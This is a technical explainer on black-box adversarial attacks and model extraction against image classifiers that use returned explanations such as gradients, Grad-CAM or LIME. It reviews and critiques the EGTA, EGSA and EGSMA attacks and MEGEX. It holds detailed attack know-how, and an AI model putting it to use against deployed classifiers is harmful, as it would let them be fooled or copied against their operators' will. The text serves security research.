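# Black-box adversarial attacks guided by explanations of the target model

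## What the attacker can see and what an explanation reveals

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An attacker who has the model's parameters can find such inputs easily by calculating how each part of the input affects the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see what it returns. Explanation-guided attacks get some of the missing information from explanations, which describe how input features drove a decision, usually with one number per feature. The explanation may come from the target model (the model under attack) if its operator returns one with each prediction, or from a surrogate model, which the attacker has full access to and uses in place of the target.

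Operators have legitimate reasons for returning explanations, including reliability, fairness and compliance with data regulation (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022, *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*). The paper also points out that explanation methods draw on the model's parameters and gradients, so an operator who hides the model but publishes its explanations still reveals something about it. How much they reveal depends on the kind of explanation and on what else the attacker can see.

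### How small a change has to be

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image classifier that correctly labels a picture "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than "tiger cat". A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one label that the attacker picked in advance, such as "bus".

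The perturbation budget is a number that limits how large a "slight" change may be. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances commonly used to measure that change. Suppose the cat picture is greyscale and 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4.

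- The L0 distance counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes: 0.5.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

Suppose the attacker instead changes all 10,000 pixels by 0.005 each. The L2 distance is again 0.5, but L0 has risen to 10,000 and L∞ has dropped to 0.005. Two attacks with the same L2 budget can therefore look very different, and Carlini and Wagner take no position on which distance comes closest to human perception. A success rate (the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies within the perturbation and query limits) is hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with it.

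### What comes back from a query

A query consists of one input sent to the target and the target's response. The least informative response is a label alone, such as "tiger cat". Some services also return scores, such as 0.81 for tiger cat and 0.02 for bus. A small change to the input shifts the scores slightly but usually leaves the label unchanged. Some services also return an explanation.

That last kind of access goes beyond the usual black-box assumption. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards body NIST (2025) defines query access as receiving predictions, "labels or model confidences", and does not include explanations. Quan and colleagues add an explanation to the response, alongside scores in one set of attacks and only a label in another. Any of these attackers might also have a surrogate, which they can inspect without querying the target.

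*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark with 29 query-based attacks, sorts black-box methods into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks, as does most of the literature.

Score-based attacks use the probabilities or scores that the target returns. An attacker can change one pixel value slightly, query again, and divide the change in score by the change in pixel value. This approximates one component of the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the score responds to each pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so practical attacks usually change many pixels at once in random directions and average the results. Other score-based attacks evolve a population of candidate images instead of estimating a gradient, keeping the images with the best scores. Brendel and colleagues note that a defender can disrupt numerical gradient estimates by adding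 randomness to the model.

Decision-based attacks, also called hard-label attacks, use only the target's predicted label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, which can be pure noise, and gradually moves it towards the original. Each step tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant and, if the image is still misclassified, a small move towards the original. When about half the sideways moves leave the image misclassified, the decision boundary is close to flat at that scale and the step size is about right. On 250 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet-50, the attack's median perturbation was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack but larger than that of DeepFool, both of which use the model's gradients. The Boundary Attack needs many queries because each one reveals only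 whether the image is misclassified.

Transfer-based attacks build an adversarial example on a surrogate model in the hope that it will also fool the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to make the same mistakes. These attacks can work without queries, but the attacker has to obtain or train a suitable surrogate. Brendel and colleagues also describe a defence (training on adversarial examples from several other models) that had stopped most such attacks in a 2017 competition. Many attacks combine these types. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that creates its first candidates on a surrogate and then refines them using the target's scores.

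It is less clear whether anyone outside a laboratory uses such attacks. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by running an optimisation.

### Eight ways to explain a prediction

S(x) denotes the score of one class on an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) defines an explanation method in general form as a function that takes the input and the class and returns one importance score per input dimension. For images, an attribution map displays these scores as a picture of pixel importance. The method or module that produces explanations for a classifier is called its interpreter.

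The simplest explanation is the input gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ for every feature i. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it in a single backward pass. At each pixel, they displayed its largest absolute value across the three colour channels.

Such maps are noisy, so *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages them over M copies of the image with random noise added: (1/M) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂xᵢ. Some versions, such as the formula in *BayesGrad* (2018), drop the sign before averaging, so it cannot be recovered later.

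Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a baseline b, often a black image. It assigns feature i the value (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x. These values add up to S(x) − S(b), so they divide the difference in score among the features rather than measuring how sensitive the score is to each one.

Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass at the network's ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The true gradient flows back through a ReLU only where the unit's input was positive. An older technique, the deconvolutional network, passes the backward signal only where that signal is itself positive. Simonyan and colleagues compare these two rules. Guided Backpropagation applies both conditions, which produces crisper images that no longer show the true gradient.

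Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the last convolutional layer. It requires a network that averages each channel of that layer over the image and feeds the averages into one linear output layer. The map at each location is Σ wₖAₖ, where Aₖ is the activation of channel k there and wₖ is the output weight linking that channel to the class. Grad-CAM removes this architectural requirement by computing the weights from gradients. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes, it takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages it over all locations to get one weight per channel, then forms the weighted sum of the channels and sets negative values to zero. Both methods give a coarse heatmap, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

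LIME and SHAP need nothing from inside the model. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe it, LIME makes many altered copies x′ of the input, queries the model f on each, and fits a linear model g to the answers by minimising

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where π gives more weight to copies near the original and Ω penalises a complicated g. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The common version of SHAP solves a similar regression, with weights chosen so that each coefficient approximates a Shapley value. This is an idea from game theory: a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. Either method can take around 1,000 queries for one explanation, according to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026).

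| Method | What it requires | Does the usual display keep the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Model internals | No, it shows absolute values |
| SmoothGrad | Model internals | Usually not |
| Integrated Gradients | Model internals | The numbers have signs; image maps often drop them |
| Guided Backpropagation | Model internals | In part, but the signs may differ from the gradient's |
| CAM | Model internals and a particular architecture | No direction for individual pixels |
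| Grad-CAM | Model internals | No, negative values become zero |
| LIME | Queries only | Yes |
| SHAP | Queries only, in its model-agnostic form | Yes, usually as two colours |

"Model internals" means that whoever computes the explanation must have the model itself. The target's operator can compute the explanation and send it to the attacker, who can otherwise compute one only on a surrogate model.

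The sign of a pixel's relevance matters to an attacker, who wants to know whether to make the pixel lighter or darker. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review of the field, defines relevance as a number between 0 and 1, which excludes negative values. That's fine for a person who wants to see whether the classifier relied on the cat or the carpet in an image.

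### Three pixels by hand

Take an image of three grey pixels and a linear classifier with the score

S = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃,

which outputs "cat" when S is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) the score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the label is "cat". The input gradient is (2, −3, 0.5). Those are the weights, and they would be the same for any other image. One explanation has handed over the whole model, apart from any constant term.

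With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker's best move is to push every pixel by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The score becomes 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.15 = −0.05, which flips the label. There are eight ways to push three pixels up or down by 0.1, and this is the only one that works. (The next best, with the third pixel pushed the wrong way, leaves the score at 0.05.) An attacker who sees only labels would have to search among the eight. One who sees scores could recover the weights in four queries, using the original image plus one nudge per pixel, while one who sees the signed gradient needs only a single response.

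Under an L0 budget of one pixel, the attacker also needs the sizes of the weights. Raising the second pixel from 0.3 to 0.47 flips the label, while turning the third pixel fully black only lowers the score to 0.3. An explanation without signs, (2, 3, 0.5), is still useful here because it identifies the second pixel as the one to change, leaving the attacker just two directions to try. For the L∞ attack, the same explanation doesn't rule out any of the eight possible sign combinations.

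Even a signed explanation can mislead an attacker. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (1.2, −0.9, 0.2) for this image, which ranks the first pixel above the second although the score is more sensitive to the second. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 it gives (0.2, 0.6, −0.05). The second pixel's value is now positive because the pixel is darker than the baseline and darkening it raises the "cat" score. An attacker who mistook that value for a positive gradient would darken the pixel to lower the score, and would raise it instead. An attacker who knows the baseline can recover the gradient here by dividing by xᵢ − bᵢ, since 0.6/(−0.2) = −3, but in a deep network this division gives only an average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. SHAP has the same problem because it also measures contributions relative to a reference.

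The three-pixel attack is a small version of an experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The experiment used a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. If n pixels have an average absolute weight of m, moving each by ε changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ distance stays at ε.

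### Why the arithmetic holds only nearby

In a deep network, the gradient changes from one input to the next. Simonyan and colleagues justify the input gradient with a first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation that is only guaranteed to hold near the image.

The three-pixel attack fails if the model has one extra unit that adds 8 × max(0, x₂ − 0.35) to the score. At the original image, x₂ is 0.3, so the new term is zero and the gradient is still (2, −3, 0.5). But the step to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) takes x₂ past 0.35, so the term adds 0.4 and the score is 0.35, which is still "cat". The gradient at the new point is (2, 5, 0.5), so the correct direction for the second pixel has reversed.

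How much of a problem this is in practice is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for a single step along the sign of the gradient to work, which is the step their fast gradient sign method takes. With a step of 0.25 per pixel, it made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linearity directly and found many separate linear pieces on the way to the adversarial image, more densely packed than in random directions. This counts against the theory more than against the attack, because the step can cross many linear pieces as long as the score is lower at the end. Still, Carlini and Wagner report that many small steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, work better than one large step, and a black-box attacker needs another query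 for each new explanation from the target.

### Four uses of an explanation

An attacker who receives an explanation close to the gradient can estimate the gradient by searching mainly in the explanation's direction and using queries to correct it. Quan and colleagues base their attacks on this idea and include a separate variant for explanations that have lost their signs.

Explanations also help the attacker choose which features to change. This is useful when a tight L0 budget allows few changes, or when the input is something like text or software, where the attacker picks a word or program property to alter and can't change everything slightly. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, found that an average of 36% of the feature changes per model in successful attacks had pushed towards the original, correct label. An attacker could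 avoid such wasted changes by checking the sign of each feature's weight beforehand.

A coarse heatmap doesn't show which way to change individual pixels, but it can mark a region to search. Abdukhamidov and colleagues generate their starting perturbations along edges in the image that lie inside the attribution map. They take the map from a surrogate because they have no access to the target's interpreter.

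The same attack tries to match the original explanation. If a person checks the attribution map alongside the label, the attacker looks for an input that changes the label but leaves the map looking the same.

In all four uses the attacker wants a wrong prediction, whereas in a related line of work the attacker wants only a wrong explanation. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a black-box attack that uses explanations from another class to alter an image so that its explanation changes while the predicted class stays roughly the same. In work by Slack and colleagues, the adversary is the model's own operator. They built classifiers that used race alone to classify real records but applied a harmless rule to the synthetic records that LIME and SHAP generate, and the resulting explanations did not list race among the important features.

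## Using returned explanations to estimate the target's gradient

A gradient estimated from queries is usually inaccurate, because a few dozen answers must determine the direction of a vector with 150,528 components. Quan and colleagues built three attacks that use a returned explanation to improve the estimate. They attribute the attacks' success to less noise in the estimate, but their variance formula omits a term, and once that term is included, the reduction in noise no longer explains the results.

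### From random probes to a gradient

A probe is a small random change to the image: a list u with one random number for each pixel value. The attacker queries the target with the probe added and again with it subtracted, and divides the difference between the two scores by the size of the change:

[S(x + δu) − S(x − δu)] / 2δ.

For a small δ this comes to u·g, the slope of the score in the direction u. Here g is the true gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. One slope is only one number. To get a guess at the whole gradient out of it, the attacker multiplies the probe by its slope and averages the results over B probes:

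estimate = (1/B) Σ (u_b·g) u_b.

The three-pixel classifier with gradient (2, −3, 0.5) illustrates the source of the noise. The probe (1, −1, 1) has slope 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5 and yields the guess (5.5, −5.5, 5.5). The probe (1, 1, −1) has slope −1.5 and yields (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5). Their average is (2, −3.5, 3.5). The first two entries are about right, but the third is seven times too large, because each slope combines the effects of all three pixels and the method uses the whole slope to estimate each pixel's entry. Over many probes, the other pixels' contributions to each entry have random signs and cancel out. Adding the probes (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) brings the average to exactly (2, −3, 0.5).

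In a photograph, each entry picks up interference from 150,527 others. Suppose the entries of u are standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (u·g)u is then g, so the estimate has no bias. But a single guess has an average squared length of (n + 2)|g|², where n is the number of pixel values and |g| the length of the gradient, because a probe has a squared length of about n. Subtracting |g|² for the part that is signal and dividing by B gives the total variance, added up over all entries:

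(n + 1)|g|²/B.

With n = 150,528 and B = 50, which takes 100 queries, the variance is about 3,011 times |g|², so the noise is about 55 times as long as the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is about 1/√(1 + (n + 1)/B), or 0.018. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 50,000 probes.

Rescaling the estimate doesn't make it accurate. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a formula for the error that remains when the attacker multiplies the estimate by the best possible constant. For 50 evenly spread probes in 150,528 dimensions, the remaining error is 99.97% of the gradient's squared norm.

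An attacker can still use such an estimate, though progress is slow. A step along it lowers the score a little, and the noise in successive steps partly cancels. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, 4,000 probes (8,000 queries) would add up to a direction whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.16.

Hard-label attacks get less information from the target. In the version that Quan and colleagues use, the attacker keeps an image on the decision boundary, where some probes land inside the class the attacker wants and others land outside it. The attacker adds the probes that land inside and subtracts the others to get a rough direction into that class.

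### Mixing the explanation into the probe

The Explanation-guided Transfer Attack (EGTA) replaces the purely random probe with a mixture:

u_b = √λ u + √(1 − λ) e.

Here e is the returned explanation, scaled to length 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. Setting λ to 1 removes the explanation from the attack, while setting it to 0 makes every probe equal to e. Quan and colleagues fixed λ at 0.9 in their experiments.

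How well this works depends on c, the cosine between e and g. An explanation that points exactly the wrong way does no harm, because its slope is negative and multiplying by the slope reverses it. Wrong signs on only some of the pixels do make the estimate worse. In the three-pixel example, stripping the signs from the gradient gives (2, 3, 0.5), whose cosine with the true gradient is only −0.36. Integrated Gradients has a cosine of 0.94 with a black baseline and −0.62 with a mid-grey one, so the operator's choice of baseline changes how much an attacker learns, even though that choice has nothing to do with security.

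### Scaling the probe when the signs are missing

If the target returns only absolute values, |e|, the Explanation-guided Sampling Attack (EGSA) uses them to decide how strongly to shake each pixel:

u_b = √λ u + √(1 − λ) |e| ⊙ u,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Pixels with a large explanation value get larger random changes, and the queries have to settle which direction lowers the score. The gain comes from shrinking the effective dimension. Suppose one pixel value in a hundred carried the whole gradient and the explanation identified those 1,505 values. Fifty probes confined to them would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.18 instead of 0.018.

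Quan and colleagues also prove that this is the best the attacker can do without signs. They compare the distribution of EGSA's probes with one that incorporates the signed explanation, and show that no distribution with independent pixels comes closer to the signed one. The independent version keeps how much each pixel varies but loses the signs' information about whether two pixels should move together or in opposite directions.

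If |e| has length 1, as in EGTA, the printed formula produces probes that are practically the same as random ones. A typical entry of |e| is then about 0.0026, so the factor multiplying a typical pixel's random number is 0.9495 instead of 0.9487. EGSA beat the attack without explanations in several settings, so the experiments presumably used a larger scale for |e|. The proof also treats the two terms of the formula as independent, though both contain the same u.

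### Training a surrogate to agree with the explanation

Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps and Guided Backpropagation's altered gradients do not point along g, so mixing them into probes can mislead the attacker. The Explanation-Guided Surrogate Model Attack (EGSMA) uses them as training material instead. The attacker takes a surrogate and fine-tunes it on a loss with two parts,

L = L_pred + α L_expln, with α between 0 and 1.

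L_expln is the distance between the target's explanation and the one the attacker computes on the surrogate. L_pred should penalise the surrogate for ranking another class above the label the target gave, but the printed formula seems to have its sign reversed, since minimising it would make the surrogate rank that label lower. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradient to guide the search on the target.

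EGSMA thus uses an explanation that is useless as a direction to obtain a gradient that may be useful. However, the attacker must know which explanation method the operator runs and be able to differentiate through it, which rules out LIME because its explanation comes from a separate regression.

Quan and colleagues therefore recommend EGTA when the attacker has a signed explanation close to the gradient, and they put SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in that group. They recommend EGSMA for Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and EGSA for any explanation reduced to absolute values. They think the attacker can tell which case applies by looking at the returned explanations. Hiding the signs therefore makes the attack harder, but the explanations still help the attacker.

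### Bias, variance and a missing term

Quan and colleagues justify EGTA by showing that it trades a little bias for less variance. The bias is easy to verify. With standard normal u, the random and fixed parts of the probe are independent, and the average estimate is

λg + (1 − λ)(e·g)e.

This differs from g by (1 − λ) times the part of g that e misses. The squared length of the difference, which the paper calls the bias, is

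(1 − λ)²|g|²(1 − c²).

It disappears when e lies exactly along g. At λ = 0.9 it never exceeds 1% of |g|², and it tilts the average estimate away from the gradient by at most about three degrees.

For the variance, the paper prints

(|g|²/B)[λ²(n + 1) + 4λ(1 − λ)c²].

To check it, take one guess, (u_b·g)u_b, and average its squared length. Write u_b as a random part √λ u plus a fixed part √(1 − λ) e. Every product with an odd number of random factors averages to zero. What remains, in units of |g|², is:

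- λ²(n + 2) from the products with only random factors
- λ(1 − λ)(c²n + 4c² + 1) from the mixed products
- (1 − λ)²c² from the products with only fixed factors.

Subtracting the squared length of the average estimate, which is λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)c² + (1 − λ)²c², and dividing by B leaves

(|g|²/B)[λ²(n + 1) + λ(1 − λ)(c²(n + 2) + 1)].

The two results differ by a term that grows with n. The paper's appendix counts six mixed products and treats all six as equal, but only four are. In one of the other two, the random part is multiplied by itself and contributes its full squared length, λn. The fixed part of the probe measures the slope along e quite accurately, but the attacker then multiplies the whole probe, including its random part, by that slope, which adds a random component to the estimate.

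The missing term matters at the experiment's settings. With n = 150,528, B = 50 and λ = 0.9, the variance without any explanation is 3,011|g|². For a perfect explanation (c = 1), the printed formula lowers it to 2,439|g|², a fall of 19%. The corrected formula gives 2,710|g|², a fall of only 10%, and the cosine with the gradient rises from 0.018 to 0.019, which an attacker would hardly notice. The gain is small because the random part of the probe has length of about 368, while the explanation's part has length 0.316.

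Variance is also a poor measure of what the attacker gains. An explanation e at right angles to the gradient (c = 0) is useless, yet the variance at λ = 0.9 still falls by 19%. The average estimate shrinks by 10% along with the noise, so its direction is no more accurate. At λ = 0 the variance is zero for any explanation, because every estimate then lies along e.

### Shorter probes change the picture

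All this assumes that each entry of u has variance 1. Quan and colleagues do not specify the variance when they define the attack, set it to 1 for the derivation, and do not give the value they used in the experiments. If it was 1/n, a random probe would have a length of about 1, the same as e. This rescaling makes no difference for ordinary random probes, but it matters a great deal for the mixture because it changes the length of u relative to e.

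The fixed part of the probe is still 0.316 long, and the random part is now 0.949. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to g, so the random part contributes a slope of around 0.002|g|, while the fixed part contributes 0.316|g| if the explanation is perfect. Every probe therefore has almost the same slope, and the estimate is close to a plain average of the probes. Averaging 50 probes shrinks the random part to about 0.949/√50 = 0.134 and leaves the fixed part at 0.316. The estimate's cosine with the gradient is then about 0.316/√(0.316² + 0.134²), or 0.92.

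So the same formula, with the same λ and the same 100 queries, gives a cosine of either 0.019 or 0.92. If the explanation is imperfect, the second attacker's estimate has a cosine of about 0.92c with the gradient. For c = 0.5 this is roughly 0.46, which is still 25 times better than random probing. The drawback is that the average estimate points almost entirely along e, and more probes at the same point would not move it closer to g.

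### What happened on ResNet-50

Quan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 100 photographs that it classified correctly. The score-based attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label within an L2 budget of 1.25. The hard-label attack started from an image of the desired class and moved it towards the original photograph, succeeding once the L2 distance between them fell to 12.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 1.25 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel value by less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, and a change of 12.5 alters it by about eight steps.

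The table gives success rates in per cent after 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 queries.

| Explanation and attack | Scores, 1,000 | Scores, 4,000 | Scores, 8,000 | Labels, 1,000 | Labels, 4,000 | Labels, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6.7 | 10 | 20 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 18.6 |
| Gradient, EGTA | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Gradient, EGSA | 10.0 | 23.3 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 55.9 |
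| Gradient, EGSMA | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 46.6 |
| SmoothGrad, EGTA | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| SmoothGrad, EGSA | 17.7 | 27.1 | 48.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 32.2 |
| SmoothGrad, EGSMA | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, EGTA | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 57.6 | 76.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, EGSA | 6.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 32.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, EGSMA | 11.7 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 33.9 |

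When the explanation is the raw gradient, EGTA succeeds on 76.7% of images with scores and 1,000 queries, against 6.7% for the attack without explanations. A 10% cut in variance could not produce a gap this large, so the experiments very probably used short probes and the attack more or less followed the explanation.

The stalls fit the same reading. EGTA with Integrated Gradients levels off at 23.3% after 1,000 queries, and with SmoothGrad it levels off at 26.7%. Quan and colleagues attribute this to the estimator's bias. That seems right for short probes, but the bias in their formula is too small to stop an attack. With labels only, attacks using either explanation keep improving, perhaps because a query budget ten times as large lets them make progress with only a rough direction.

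These figures also don't fit well with some of the paper's advice. In the score-based setting, EGSMA does far better than EGTA with SmoothGrad at every query count, although Quan and colleagues recommend EGTA for that explanation. Their claim that EGSMA beats two earlier methods that use a prior direction is only partly true. One of these, a version of the method in Cheng and colleagues, reached 20.0% at 1,000 queries when Quan and colleagues gave it Integrated Gradients, compared with 11.7% for EGSMA. The other, a hard-label attack named QEBA, takes its directions from five surrogate models and needs no explanation from the target. At 8,000 queries it reached 39.0%, better than EGSMA with Integrated Gradients and about twice the plain attack's result.

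The results for other explanations appear mostly as curves. With Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, EGTA did poorly when it had scores and worse than using no explanation when it had only labels. EGSA gained little from either one or from LIME. EGSMA gained more from Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which cut its queries by a factor of two to three in the score-based setting.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Most of the score-based rates are multiples of one thirtieth, and most of the hard-label rates are multiples of one fifty-ninth, which would fit samples of 30 and 59 images better than samples of 100. If so, the gap between 23.3% and 20.0% is a single image, though the gap between 76.7% and 6.7% would still be meaningful.

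### Why estimate a gradient the target has handed over?

An attacker who receives the raw gradient could run the standard white-box attack with one query per step, following each gradient and then requesting a new one. EGTA instead uses 100 queries on 50 probes and, with short probes, gets a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.92, while the explanation it started from had a cosine of 1. In this access model, each of those 100 queries also returns an explanation, which EGTA discards.

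The method of Cheng and colleagues mixes random probes with a prior direction, normally a surrogate's gradient. The attacker first estimates the cosine between that direction and the true gradient, then uses a formula to calculate the best mixture from the cosine, the number of probes and the dimension. For 50 probes and n = 150,528, the attacker should ignore the prior if its cosine is below about 0.0026, use it alone if its cosine is above about 0.026, and mix it with probes only in the narrow range between. Almost any useful explanation would have a cosine above this range, so the attacker should use it without probes.

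Even the best mixture can gain only a limited amount from the probes. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along e and along 50 random directions at right angles to it, and combines these measurements optimally. The squared cosine with the gradient is then about c² + (1 − c²) × 50/n. For c = 0.5, the probes raise the cosine from 0.5 to 0.5002. Such combinations are useful when the prior is weak or several priors are available. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses a similar projection to incorporate the gradients of several surrogates into hard-label attacks, and derives the expected cosine of the resulting estimates.

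Some queries are still useful. The attacker may not know what the returned numbers represent, but two queries along e can show whether moving that way raises the score, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged. An explanation may also describe a slightly different quantity from the one under attack. EGTA's definition takes the explanation from the logit, the raw class score the network computes before converting scores into probabilities, while the attack tries to lower the probability. The probability of "tiger cat" also depends on the logits of every other class, so its gradient points in a different direction. This may be why EGTA with the "true" gradient stayed at 76.7% between 1,000 and 4,000 queries.

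The paper reports no results for an attack that steps along e without probing. Without that comparison, it is hard to be sure how much of EGTA's success comes from estimation. Based on the arithmetic above, probably very little of it does when the explanation is the raw gradient. The closest available test is the method of Cheng and colleagues with the target's raw gradient as its prior. By its own rule, that method should have dropped the probes and followed the gradient, yet it reached only 50.0% at 1,000 queries.

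### Copying the model from its explanations

An attacker can also save the explanations from many queries and train a copy of the target on them, which is called model extraction. The attacker then uses the copy as a surrogate. EGSMA is a limited version of this, since it fine-tunes an existing surrogate for the attack at hand.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) worked out how few queries an attacker needs to reconstruct simple models. One gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model, as the three-pixel example showed. For a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, they prove that about h log h queries are enough if each returns the gradient and the score. If queries returned only scores, the attacker would need a number at least proportional to h times the input dimension.

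Their method relies on such a network being piecewise linear. The gradient stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and runs a binary search along it for two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the two gradients is the contribution of a single unit. In the earlier example with the extra term 8 × max(0, x₂ − 0.35), the gradient is (2, −3, 0.5) on one side of the boundary and (2, 5, 0.5) on the other, so the hidden unit contributes (0, 8, 0). (The theorem covers networks without constants such as 0.35, but the search is the same.) The attacker can't tell from a jump whether the unit switched on or off, and settles the signs by solving 2h equations built from the target's scores.

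No such theorem covers deep networks. For those, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients on images from the same source as the target's training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 queries without gradients. SmoothGrad explanations worked practically as well as raw gradients, so the averaging did not protect the operator here.

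Gradients helped less with larger targets. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, they cut the number of queries by a factor of ten, and only up to an accuracy of 75%. The reduction also depended on whether the attacker guessed the target's architecture. It was still tenfold when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18, but very small when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

Quan and colleagues later tried the same matching with other explanation types, assuming an attacker who knows the target's architecture and has part of its training data. On CIFAR-10, matching raw gradients or Guided Backpropagation saved 84% of the 10,000 queries needed to bring the copy within 25 percentage points of the target's accuracy. That saves $2,100 at their assumed price of $0.25 per query. On chest X-rays, matching raw gradients, LIME or Guided Backpropagation made the copy worse. Only Grad-CAM clearly helped, narrowing the accuracy gap from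 42 points to 30 with 2,000 queries. Hardly any explanation type helped on motion-sensor data. Quan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which made the target's predictions so confident that its gradients were almost zero and gave the copy little to match.

Unlike the attacks above, *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) does not require the attacker to have suitable images to send. The attacker instead trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. Training the generator requires the gradient of that disagreement with respect to the image, which depends partly on the target's gradient. Earlier data-free attacks estimated the target's gradient with random probes, the method described at the start of this section, whereas *MEGEX* obtains it from the returned explanation.

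On CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy was 95.5%, MEGEX produced a copy with 92.3% accuracy after 20 million queries. The rival method, which used one random probe for each generated image, reached 80.6%, below the 88.1% originally reported for it. The gap was larger after one million queries, when MEGEX had reached 72.1% and the rival 33.6%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, both methods ended at 92.5%, so the explanations made no difference to the final accuracy.

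That attack requires the service to return the full list of probabilities and a separate gradient for every class, but an operator explaining a decision would normally explain only the predicted class. At $0.25 a query, 20 million queries would cost $5 million.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 attacks that use explanations to compromise privacy or model secrecy, 13 of them on extraction. It draws a similar distinction between raw gradients and other explanations. It describes access to raw gradients as nearly equivalent to white-box access for learning the model, even though the parameters stay hidden. Processed gradients are less reliable. According to the survey, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped MEGEX on SVHN and a set of clothing images but were less effective on CIFAR-10. LIME and SHAP can guide the extraction of simple models of tabular data, in one case a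 logistic regression on breast-cancer records with 100 queries, but their scores for individual pixels were too uninformative to help with images.

The survey's main criticism is that many papers introduce an explanation together with a new optimiser, query strategy or architecture, then attribute the whole improvement to the explanation. In one of the cleaner comparisons it covers, which kept the design fixed and added only the explanations, the copy's accuracy rose by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. These gains are useful but far smaller than the hundredfold savings on small networks.

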